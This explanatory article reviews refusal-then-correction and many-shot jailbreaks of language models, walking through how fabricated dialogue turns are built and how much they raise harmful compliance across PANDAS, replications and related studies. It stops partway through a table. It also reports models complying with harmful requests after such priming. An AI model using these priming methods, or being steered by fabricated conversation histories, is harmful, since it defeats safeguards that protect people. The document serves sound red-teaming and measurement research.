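# Refusal-then-correction demonstrations: how a fabricated corrected refusal may raise harmful compliance in language models

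## What is a refusal-then-correction demonstration?

A refusal-then-correction demonstration is a short invented conversation placed in a language model's prompt before a real harmful request, in the hope of making the model more likely to answer that request. In the invented conversation, a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. The user says the reply was inadequate and asks for another try, and the assistant then answers. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) introduced the technique in *PANDAS* as "negative demonstration", a refinement of many-shot jailbreaking, an older attack that fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant never refuses.

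Both attacks exploit the form in which a chat model receives a conversation.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it, one token at a time. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text, then turn it into a chat model by training it further on text formatted as messages. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers, explains that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Software converts the list of messages into that sequence. Each message has a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions, which usually come first. Control tokens, which people chatting never see, mark where each turn begins and ends. These tokens vary between models, even between two trained from the same base model.

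Suppose a person asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger. The model receives the question between markers that open and close the user's turn, followed in most formats by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Whatever the model writes next is its reply. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. When the person asks a second question, the software sends the first question and its answer again, followed by the second question.

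An assistant turn in the prompt is text with an assistant marker in front of it, and someone other than the model can write that text. A fabricated history consists of earlier turns that the model never produced. Not every product lets users supply one. In 2024, a person ordinarily needed programming access to the model to do so, because consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not accept invented turns.

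### Refusal, and attempts to get round it

A model trained on a large share of the internet's text learns some dangerous knowledge. Developers can filter the training data, but they also train models to withhold such knowledge. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and developers train it to produce outputs that earn high ratings. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them.

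Both methods leave gaps. Human ratings can be inconsistent or systematically wrong, and adversarial training needs examples of a failure before it can correct it. More basically, a model that has learned to refuse a question may still be able to answer it, because safety training of this kind changes which reply is likely.

Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get past such safeguards and make the model produce harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several methods, including putting the request in a cipher and priming the model with examples of compliant answers. According to the report, many leading models now resist most of the listed methods, but attackers keep finding new ones. Refusal-then-correction demonstrations are a form of priming.

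### Many-shot jailbreaking

Priming works through in-context learning, in which examples in a model's prompt change its behaviour without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). In a harmless case, the prompt lists a few English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and ends with one more English word. The model supplies the French without being told to translate, but stops doing so if the examples are removed. Researchers call each example a demonstration or a "shot".

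Researchers had already tried this with harmful questions and a handful of shots, and safety-trained models mostly kept refusing. Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, then grew much larger. A typical window held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, about the length of a long essay, and some held a million or more by the spring of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary for general readers.

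In the full paper, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested what happens when the examples run into the hundreds. Each of their demonstrations paired a harmful question with an answer that complied. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real question at the end and sent the whole text as a single query. They used three kinds of test:

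- requests for help with malicious acts
- yes-or-no questions probing for traits such as psychopathy
- innocent questions to which a jailbroken model replies with insults

On Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, five shots had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions, and about 128 shots were enough for every model to adopt the harmful behaviour.

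The paper's best-known result is a formula for how the effect grows with the number of shots, n:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, averaged over many questions. It is large when harmful replies are unlikely and shrinks towards zero as they become near-certain. C sets how high it starts, α sets how fast it falls as the number of shots grows, and K is the floor it approaches. This relation is a power law, and when K is zero it appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

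As an invented example, let C be 8, α be 0.5 and K be 0, and let the harmful reply be a single word, as in the yes-or-no questions. One shot then gives a value of 8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%. Four shots give 4, or 1.8%; sixteen give 2, or 14%; sixty-four give 1, or 37%; and 256 give 0.5, or 61%. Someone who only counted harmful answers would see almost none at first and then a steep climb, even though the negative log-likelihood halves each time the number of shots quadruples. Anil and colleagues measured likelihoods because they can reveal progress while the attack still fails nearly every time. The power law therefore describes the likelihood of harmful replies and does not directly predict the percentage of requests on which an attack succeeds.

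The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions, when the team varied the number of correct examples in the prompt. They inferred that many-shot jailbreaking probably uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since different processes can produce power laws. The team described two simplified mechanisms that would produce them, but left testing these in real models to later work. Larger models are often better at learning from examples, and within the Claude 2.0 family they needed fewer shots, which is also consistent with the inference.

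These results describe older models. Before publishing, Anthropic briefed other developers and put some countermeasures in place. Later studies also found that success did not always rise steadily with the number of shots. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that prompt length mattered more than the number of shots, and that success sometimes fell as shots were added. Ma and colleagues saw a similar fall, and suggested that the small models they used may handle long inputs poorly, or that developers had since trained against attacks of certain lengths.

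The basic effect still appears in some newer models. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, placed up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt and varied how many were harmful. Harmful compliance generally rose with the number of harmful examples on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. It stayed low throughout on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

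### Adding a refusal and a correction

To illustrate what Ma and colleagues changed with a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to write poems or give out recipes. In a plain demonstration, an invented user asks for a pancake recipe and an invented assistant gives one. The paper's notation for this is ⟨q, a⟩, a question and an answer.

The refusal-then-correction version keeps the question and answer and inserts two turns between them. The user asks for the pancake recipe, and the assistant refuses. The user replies that this did not address the question and asks the assistant to try again. The assistant then gives the recipe, word for word as in the plain version. The notation becomes ⟨q, a₋, q₋, a⟩, where a₋ is the refusal and q₋ is the correction message. Because the new turns go inside an existing demonstration, the number of demonstrations stays the same. An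 attacker can alter one demonstration or many and leave the others plain.

The person who writes the prompt invents all four parts, including the correction message. That message might look like the one authentic part because it sits in a user's turn, but it replies to a refusal that the model never gave.

The real request, such as one for a poem about autumn, comes after the last demonstration. The experimenters score the model's first response to it. If the model declines, the attempt has failed, and nobody follows up with a correction. The attack therefore differs from arguing with a model after it has actually refused, because all the arguing is written into the prompt before the model responds.

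The word "negative" comes from research on prompts that show a mistake and then its correction, so that the model avoids the mistake. Here the invented user treats the refusal as the mistake, although refusing a harmful question is correct by the standards of safety training. If the exchange ended at the refusal, it would be a refusal-only demonstration, which other researchers have proposed as a defence.

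*PANDAS* makes two other changes to many-shot jailbreaking. One inserts praise from the user before the next question, and the other selects demonstration topics to suit the request. Praise and correction are both feedback turns, meaning user turns that judge the assistant's previous reply. The paper's headline figures come from combining both changes with the corrected refusal. The corrected refusal alone had a much smaller effect, raising the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by about two to nine percentage points.

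### Deciding whether an attack worked

Those percentages are attack success rates. Each is the share of harmful requests for which a judge scores the attack as successful. A judge here is anything that reads a reply and returns yes or no.

Ma and colleagues used two judges. The first is a list of refusal phrases, and an attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them. The second is another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which classifies the reply as harmful or safe. The list takes little compute and anyone can check its results, but it detects only the absence of a familiar refusal. If the model in the example answered the request for a poem with a few remarks about autumn weather, the list would record a success, although a competent judge model would detect that the reply contains no poem.

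Something similar happened with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Ma and colleagues ran their full method, with 128 demonstrations, on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions. The success rate was 79.04% (411 requests) according to the phrase list, but 16.35% (85 requests) according to the judge model. When the researchers read the replies, they found that Qwen often produced harmless text loosely related to the request, without any stock refusal phrase. Even without an attack, the list scored about one in six of the bare instructions as a success, while the judge model found two successes in the entire set.

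The measured success rate can also be higher with the judge model than with the phrase list. With eight plain demonstrations on GLM-4-9B, another small open model, it was 34.23% with the judge model and 24.61% with the phrase list. Presumably some replies contained a phrase from the list but still gave harmful help.

Judge models also make mistakes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama-Guard-3-8B agreed with the consensus of human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five disagreements, the judge labeled a reply compliant that the raters considered safe. If the same pattern holds for the replies that Ma and colleagues collected, their judge-model figures are slightly too high, but a sample of 97 replies from different experiments cannot establish that.

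The number of attempts allowed per request also affects the reported success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate usually counts successful requests, not successful attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Ma and colleagues allowed three attempts per request and counted any success, so a request with a 20% chance on each attempt would have a 49% chance of being counted as a success. Every method in their comparison had three attempts, so this does not favour one over another, but it does make the percentages higher than a single attempt would.

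Some studies instead report a compliance rate, the share of requests that the model does not refuse. Dai and Patel do this, using a model called WildGuard to identify refusals. Like the phrase list, this measure counts an evasive or useless reply as compliance, so one paper's compliance rate is not the same quantity as another's attack success rate.

The choice of judge seems to affect measured success rates more than it affects how models rank. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a keyword judge and a judge model to 38,947 replies from 79 models. The keyword judge counted more successes, but the two judges ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

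They are not immune, however. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

expected success rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate (unrelated to the α in the power law), TPR is the share of real successes that the judge correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. One system scores 60% and the other 46% because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each. The same can happen with two attacks on a single model. If inserting a refusal and a correction changes the style of the model's replies, it may also change how often the judge misclassifies them, which could matter when plain and corrected demonstrations differ by only a few percentage points.

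## How much does it raise harmful compliance?

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Ma and colleagues reported a gain of about two to nine percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. They then reran their experiments with a new set of demonstrations. In the July version, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.25 points, or one to five extra successes among several hundred requests. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

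The larger figures are still worth examining closely, because the first version's component results are available in detail and show how fragile a gain of a few points can be.

### The experiment

The team attacked five small open models released in 2024, each with seven to nine billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, OLMo-2-7B and OpenChat-3.6-8B. Long prompts take a lot of memory, and using small models made it possible to run hundreds of demonstrations. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an attack's success varied little within a family of models but a great deal between families. If that holds here, results on a small Llama are some evidence about larger Llamas but not much evidence about other companies' models.

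The harmful requests came from AdvBench and from HarmBench, another standard set, which has 400 requests. About a quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyright, and most models comply with these without any attack. This is largely why Llama-3.1-8B, given no demonstrations, scored 20.75% on HarmBench and 0.19% on AdvBench in the published version.

The first version used up to 128 shots and the published version up to 256, except on OLMo and OpenChat, whose context windows fit only 32 and 64 shots respectively. Each of the three attempts per request used newly drawn demonstrations.

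The full method, PANDAS, combines corrected refusals with praise and a selected mix of topics. It picks the praise, refusals and correction messages at random from ten wordings of each, so no result depends on a single wording. Plain many-shot jailbreaking draws evenly from twelve topics, whereas PANDAS uses a search program to try different mixes on the target model and keep the one that works best for each category of request. PANDAS is therefore partly tuned to the model it attacks, unlike the plain attack.

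In the published version, the three changes together raised AdvBench success with 128 shots from 85.96% to 94.42% on Llama, from 4.04% to 18.65% on Qwen and from 30.77% to 44.42% on GLM. HarmBench success rose by 12 to 16 points on the three models. These combined results don't show how much of the increase comes from the corrected refusals, and the team examined the effects of the method's parts on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

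### Separating the three parts

These are the first version's results for each part, as percentages of requests that the judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored as successful.

| Demonstrations | AdvBench, 32 shots | 64 | 128 | HarmBench, 32 shots | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.92 | 45.00 | 41.92 | 38.25 | 43.00 | 40.25 |
| Corrected refusals | 40.58 | 46.92 | 45.77 | 41.00 | 47.75 | 43.00 |
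| Praise | 45.96 | 52.12 | 47.88 | 43.50 | 50.25 | 44.00 |
| Chosen topics | 43.08 | 53.27 | 48.27 | 43.75 | 47.25 | 45.50 |
| Praise and corrected refusals | 50.00 | 57.31 | 50.96 | 45.50 | 56.25 | 48.50 |
| All three | 61.35 | 74.23 | 57.69 | 58.25 | 64.25 | 55.00 |

Corrected refusals alone raise harmful compliance more than plain demonstrations do in all six columns. The largest gain, 8.7 points on AdvBench with 32 shots, amounts to 45 more successful requests out of 520. The smallest, 1.9 points on the same set with 64 shots, amounts to 10 more.

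Praise alone raised success by 3.8 to 14.0 points, more than corrected refusals alone in every column. Adding corrected refusals to demonstrations that already contained praise raised success by a further 2.0 to 6.0 points. The two effects overlap in some columns but not in others. On AdvBench with 32 shots, the separate gains sum to 22.7 points but the combination gained 18.1, while with 64 shots they sum to 9.0 and the combination gained 12.3. These differences are small, so the inconsistency may be noise.

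The table lacks two useful comparisons. It has no row for praise and chosen topics without corrected refusals, so we can't tell how much less effective the full method would be if an attacker left out the corrections. It also has no row that replaces the refusal and correction with a neutral exchange, so the gain could come from almost any interruption of the pattern. In another of the team's tests, a refusal with no correction also raised success.

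The choice of judge does not seem to explain the gain. When replies were scored with the list of refusal phrases instead of the judge model, corrected refusals added 8.5, 2.5 and 2.5 points on AdvBench and 3.5, 5.3 and 2.8 points on HarmBench. The two methods make different kinds of mistakes, so a change only in the style of the replies would probably not have moved both scores by similar amounts.

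The three-attempt rule affects how large the gain looks. If every AdvBench request were equally hard, success rates of 31.92% and 40.58% over three attempts would mean about 12% and 16% per attempt. The best result in the table, a gain of 8.7 points, would shrink to about 4 points for an attacker who tried once. Real requests differ in difficulty, which brings the single-attempt gain closer to the three-attempt gain, so the single-attempt gain is probably between 4 and 9 points.

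### How much could be chance?

A success rate measured on a few hundred requests would come out slightly differently if the experiment were run again with other requests and other random draws. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent requests, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

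For AdvBench with 32 shots, p₁ is 0.3192, p₂ is 0.4058 and n is 520, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. The gain of 8.7 points is about 2.9 standard errors, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Researchers usually want at least two standard errors before they treat a difference as more than noise. For HarmBench with 64 shots, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the gain of 4.75 points is about 1.4 standard errors. The other four gains are between 0.6 and 1.3 standard errors.

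This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because the team tested both kinds of demonstration on the same requests, and a request that succeeds either way adds no noise to the difference. Suppose that all 100 copyright requests in HarmBench succeed with both kinds. Successes among the other 300 requests would then rise from 72 to 91 with 64 shots, and those 19 extra successes would equal about 1.7 standard errors instead of 1.4. An exact calculation would require the number of requests that switched in each direction, but the tables give only totals.

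Another problem biases the result in the opposite direction. The team tried four placements for the corrected refusals (in the first demonstration, the last, all of them, or a random selection) and reported the one with the highest success rate according to the judge model. They state this rule for both praise and corrected refusals in their general description of the set-up. They give no separate rule for the component test, so this one presumably applies there too.

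Reporting the best of several results inflates the figure even when the true rates are equal. If four placements are equally effective and their errors are independent, the highest measured rate will on average be 1.03 standard errors above the true rate. For a single rate near 45%, a standard error is 2.2 points on AdvBench and 2.5 on HarmBench. Picking the best of four would therefore add a little over two points to the attack's reported rate even if the corrected refusal had no effect. The rate for plain demonstrations isn't inflated this way because they have no placement to choose.

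Subtracting that bonus leaves about 6.5 points of the largest AdvBench gain, still a little over two standard errors. The other five gains drop to about two points or less, and one falls below zero. The subtraction may be too large. All four placements were tested on the same requests, so their errors are partly correlated, which makes the bonus smaller. And if one placement really is better, part of the extra success is real, because an attacker would choose that placement.

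The column-by-column calculation also leaves out some evidence for the effect. Corrected refusals raised success in all twelve comparisons, six against plain demonstrations and six when added to praise, with an average gain of 4.1 points in each group. Those comparisons reuse the same requests, so they are far from twelve independent confirmations, and the choice of placement could account for around half of the average gain. Based on the first version alone, a fair guess is a real gain of roughly two points.

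### The published rerun

For the published version, the team built a new collection of 2,400 invented exchanges covering twelve kinds of harm. With 32 plain demonstrations, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 31.92% to 74.81% for Llama-3.1-8B. With 64, it rose from 45.00% to 85.19% on AdvBench and from 43.00% to 75.00% on HarmBench. Much of the increase presumably comes from the new demonstrations. If so, the content of the invented answers matters many times more than whether an invented refusal comes before one of them.

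Compared with this stronger baseline, corrected refusals alone raised harmful compliance by 0.2 to 1.25 points. Adding them to praise raised it by 0 to 2 points. The standard error of these differences is 2 to 3.5 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a modest one.

The team had also changed how they chose the placement, now picking whichever did best on 50 AdvBench requests with 256 shots. Luck on those 50 requests can raise the score on all 520 only slightly, and the score on HarmBench even less. The change therefore removed most of the advantage from selection, and most of the gain disappeared too. This is the expected result if selection had produced much of the original gain, but the demonstrations changed at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

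Limited room for improvement over the new baseline explains some of the drop in gains, but probably not all of it. On AdvBench with 64 shots, only 77 requests still failed at baseline. Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) is fairer, because a given change in odds produces a smaller change in percentage points near the top of the scale. In the first version, corrected refusals multiplied the odds of success on HarmBench with 64 shots by 1.21. The same factor would raise the published baseline of 75% to about 78.4%, a gain of 3.4 points. The largest gain anywhere in the published component test was 1.25 points.

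Settling the matter would take a much bigger experiment. With separate requests for each condition and a success rate near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points would require almost 10,000 requests per condition, and a gain of one point would require nearly 40,000. AdvBench and HarmBench together contain 920. Testing the same requests under both conditions and repeating each one many times would reduce the number needed considerably, but recording three attempts as a single yes or no discards most of the information gained from repetition.

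Llama-3.1-8B may also be unrepresentative for this test, because Meta gave it safety training aimed specifically at long prompts. Corrected refusals might have a larger effect on Qwen. Plain demonstrations fail there on about 95% of AdvBench requests, and the full method more than quadruples the success rate with 128 shots. But Ma and colleagues did not test the method's parts separately on Qwen, so praise and topic choice might account for the whole increase.

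### Repetitions and newer models

No published study appears to have tested corrected refusals separately on any other model, including any released in 2026. The closest thing to a replication is in *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026), which used plain many-shot jailbreaking and the full PANDAS method as baselines for the authors' own attack. He and Li had a reason to want both baselines to do poorly, but no reason to favor one over the other. They used 256 shots, and their PANDAS runs combined the corrected refusals with the praise and the topic choice.

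The table gives their success rates in percent on 50 AdvBench requests, scored by Llama Guard, and 80 HarmBench requests, scored by HarmBench's own classifier.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, PANDAS | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, PANDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 54 | 71 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
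| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 4 | 44 | 49 |

PANDAS did no better overall than plain demonstrations. Averaged over the seven models and both benchmarks, it succeeded on 18.4% of requests, compared with 20.8% for plain demonstrations. On most models, the two attacks differed by at most a handful of requests. The exceptions were on HarmBench, where PANDAS succeeded on 13 requests instead of 29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of about three standard errors, and on 44 instead of 57 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of about two.

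The AdvBench results for Claude depend on the judge. Llama Guard recorded a fall from 68% to 54%, while GPT-4, which He and Li used as a second judge, recorded a rise from 64% to 68%. With only 50 requests, neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

He and Li's results on Qwen2.5-7B can be compared directly with the original ones, because both teams attacked the model with 256 shots on the same 50 AdvBench requests and scored the replies with Llama Guard. Plain demonstrations succeeded on 10% of requests in both studies. For PANDAS, Ma and colleagues reported 22% (11 requests), while He and Li found 4% (2 requests). The difference is about 2.8 standard errors, and tuning might explain it better than chance. Ma and colleagues searched for the best mixture of topics for each target model, whereas He and Li took their settings from the published PANDAS code and appear to have used the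 same ones for every model. If so, the method's advantage may depend on tuning that does not carry over from one model to another.

The runs combined all three changes, so these results don't show that corrected refusals are useless. A poor choice of topics could have cancelled a small benefit from the corrections. But because the combined method gained nothing, the results give no evidence that the corrections help.

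Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, proposed a defence and also measured the attacks' success rates without it. With 32 shots on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain demonstrations succeeded on 10.1% to 10.5% of requests and PANDAS on 10.5% to 10.8%, a gain of at most half a point. This second set of results is harder to use because the paper describes PANDAS as adding praise and topic choice to the plain attack and never mentions corrected refusals, so the tests may have covered only two of its three parts.

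He and Li's figures also conflict with each other and with other teams' results. In their main table, plain demonstrations succeed on 39.5% of HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B with 32 shots, but elsewhere they report 22.0% with 32 shots and 39.5% with 256. On AdvBench with 32 shots, they report 43.5% for the same model, while Ma and colleagues found 3.46%. On GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues measured about 10% with 32 plain demonstrations, while He and Li had no success with 256. Different demonstrations could account for some of these gaps, since changing the demonstrations mattered a lot on Llama. But a gain of half a point means little when the baselines differ by ten points or more.

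For the most recent models, the only evidence is about jailbreaking in general. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. These tests did not measure corrected refusals, but they suggest where adding them could matter. If a model refuses nearly everything, a gain of one or two points on an attack that otherwise fails would be very hard to detect. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain demonstrations already succeed on half of the AdvBench requests, so an attacker would have little reason to add corrections.

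## What does a refusal in the conversation do without a correction?

A corrected refusal puts an example of the assistant refusing in the prompt, which an attacker would normally want to avoid. If models simply imitate the examples they see, the refusal should make them refuse more, and the correction would have to more than cancel that effect to raise compliance. Most experiments do find that a refusal in the conversation makes further refusals more likely. But in a small test by Ma and colleagues, an invented refusal with no correction seemed to help the attack, and in a 2026 study of real refusals, two commercial models complied more often after refusing something unrelated.

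### Refusal examples as a defence

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tested whether models imitate both compliance and refusal. Their attack placed up to 20 plain demonstrations of compliance before a harmful request, while their defence used one or two refusal-only demonstrations.

They first tried the defence against attacks that use no demonstrations. One of these adds a string of odd characters that a search program has optimised on other models. On Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, it succeeded on 60% of AdvBench requests. One refusal example reduced that to 12%, and two reduced it to 4%. The defence was less consistent against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Two examples lowered success from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. When the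 search program could optimise its string with the refusal examples already in the prompt, the examples reduced average success on three open models from 65% to 40%.

The team also combined the defence with their own attack on Vicuna, putting the refusals before the plain demonstrations. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Refusal examples at the start | 1 plain demonstration | 5 | 10 |
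|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| One | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| Two | 1 | 36 | 56 |

A single refusal lowered success in every column, and a second one added little.

Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model as a mixture of two simpler ones, a harmful one that always complies and a safe one that always refuses:

P = λ · P(harmful) + (1 − λ) · P(safe)

Here λ is the weight of the harmful part, which safety training makes small. A plain demonstration is much more probable under the harmful part, so seeing one shifts weight towards it. A refusal shifts weight back. Suppose that every example has the same strength, Δ. After h plain demonstrations and s refusals, the odds of a harmful reply are then

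λ / (1 − λ) · e^(Δ(h − s))

This explains why a defender needs fewer examples than an attacker. If λ is 0.01, the odds start at 99 to 1 in the defender's favor, and the attacker has to overcome them.

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the Vicuna results but not their size. It implies that each refusal cancels exactly one plain demonstration. In the experiment, the first refusal cut success with ten demonstrations from 87% to 59%, probably more than removing one demonstration would have, and the second cut it by only three more points. Under the formula, a refusal also can never raise harmful compliance.

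Later experiments on newer models also found lower compliance. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), four safety examples in the prompt brought average attack success below 10% across Llama-3.1, Qwen and Mistral models. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted refusals into longer conversations without changing the final request. Compliance fell wherever they put the refusals, and it fell more when the refusal came late, which may be why Chen and colleagues built their defence around a refusal example at the end of the prompt.

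### Refusals in real conversations

In those experiments, researchers chose where to put the refusals. Records of whole conversations show what follows when a model refuses on its own, but they make cause and effect harder to separate.

In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had a language model hold five-turn conversations with six other models in seven languages and try to steer each one towards unsafe content. A conversation counted as a success if any of the five replies was unsafe. The attack succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations. In the 29% of conversations that opened with a refusal, it succeeded only 6.64% of the time. They attribute the gap to the refusal staying in the model's context for the rest of the conversation.

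The 54.7% and 6.6% success rates are not directly comparable. The 54.7% covers all conversations, including those that opened with a refusal. It also counts the roughly 30.5% of conversations that succeeded on the first reply, which a conversation opening with a refusal cannot do. In about 40% of conversations, the first reply was neither a refusal nor unsafe. By subtraction, roughly 55% of these succeeded later, compared with 6.6% of those that opened with a refusal, so first-reply successes don't explain the gap.

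But this is a correlation, and the difficulty of the requests could explain much of it. A model would probably keep refusing a request that it refuses at once, whatever else the conversation contained. Refusal and success rates did vary with the kind of opening request. When people had written the opening for the study, models refused it 12% of the time and the conversation succeeded 61% of the time. When the opening was a direct question from a public benchmark, the rates were 49% and 45%. To isolate the effect of the refusal, the experimenters would have had to delete it from some conversations and then continue them.

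Chatbot users do something similar when they paste a refused request into a new conversation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied requests for stories, many of them sexually explicit, in a public collection of ChatGPT logs. After ChatGPT refused a sensitive request, 17% of users' next prompts were the same text, sent within two hours. Among users who retried in both the same conversation and a new one, repeated requests got past the refusal 28% of the time in the new conversation and 7% of the time in the old one.

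This is better evidence than the red-teaming figures because it compares the same people resending refused text. The 28% also roughly indicates how often a second try works by luck, since a model's replies vary between attempts. The rate was a quarter of that when the refusal was still in the conversation. But the users chose when to open a new thread. They may have done so for one kind of story and stayed in the old thread for another, and an old thread can contain much besides the refusal.

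Retrying a request in the same thread also differs from a refusal-only demonstration, in which the invented assistant refuses a different question. On a retry, the model has just refused the same request, so complying would contradict its last reply.

### The refusal-only test in *PANDAS*

In the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues tested whether the defence from Wei and colleagues works against many-shot jailbreaking. They put one refusal-only demonstration at the start of the prompt, before 8, 64 or 128 demonstrations of compliance. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 50 AdvBench requests, with three attempts at each.

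The researchers tried two versions of the refusal example. The first copied the original defence, in which the invented user gives an instruction. The second came from the researchers' own collection, so the invented user asks a question, as in the attack's other demonstrations. The table shows success rates in percent, measured with Llama Guard, for the plain attack and the full PANDAS method.

| Refusal example | Plain, 8 shots | 64 | 128 | PANDAS, 8 shots | 64 | 128 |
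|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 48 | 42 | 18 | 74 | 62 |
| Original wording | 2 | 48 | 46 | 6 | 72 | 60 |
| From their own collection | 10 | 52 | 48 | 32 | 78 | 70 |

With their own example, success rose in all six columns. They call this expected, because corrected refusals had also raised success.

With 50 requests, the rise from 2% to 10% means five successes instead of one, and the other two gains on the plain attack are two and three requests. None of the six increases reaches two standard errors. The six corresponding figures from the list of refusal phrases also increase, but these results are not independent, because every column reuses the same 50 requests on the same model. This is weak evidence that a refusal alone can help the attack.

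The difference between the two wordings is less likely to be due to chance. With eight PANDAS demonstrations, there were 3 successes with the original example and 16 with the team's own, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. Even allowing for this being the largest gap in the table, some feature of the example probably mattered. A refusal in the same format as the other demonstrations may blend into the invented conversation more than one in a different format. The team did not test this.

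The original wording may also have worked better as a defence than its results on the plain attack suggest. With eight plain demonstrations, only one request succeeded to begin with, so there was almost nothing to prevent. With eight PANDAS demonstrations, successes fell from nine to three. At 64 and 128 shots, the results changed little, as the mixture formula would predict for one refusal among so many examples of compliance.

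If the increase with the team's own example is real, it is hard to reconcile with their explanation of corrected refusals. They argue that the correction shows the model how to handle a refusal and guides it towards complying, but an uncorrected refusal contains no such guidance. The uncorrected refusal raised success by 4 points with 64 shots and 6 points with 128, more than corrected refusals had on the full AdvBench set. These figures are far too noisy to show that the uncorrected refusal works better, but they provide no evidence that the correction adds anything.

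### The door-in-the-face study

In social psychology, the door-in-the-face technique means making a large request, being refused, and then asking for the smaller thing one wanted all along. In the original field experiment, published in 1975, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 17% of those who received only the smaller request.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine commercial models. The main experiment used 60 small requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. In the large version, the user asks for a ranking of every agency, a declaration that the ranking is objectively correct, and a statement that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed.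 Jordan kept only small requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries.

Each conversation ended with the small question, word for word. There were four conditions:

- The small question was the whole conversation.
- The model first answered a harmless factual question about the same type of institution.
- The model first received the large version of the same question.
- The model first received the large version of a question on an unrelated topic.

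The models wrote all their own replies, so the refusals were real. Jordan ran each question ten times per condition. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both labeled it compliant. The table shows the percentage of compliant replies to the small question. The figures for the harmless question come from a separate run, in which the rates for direct questions were within about two percentage points of those shown here.

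| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
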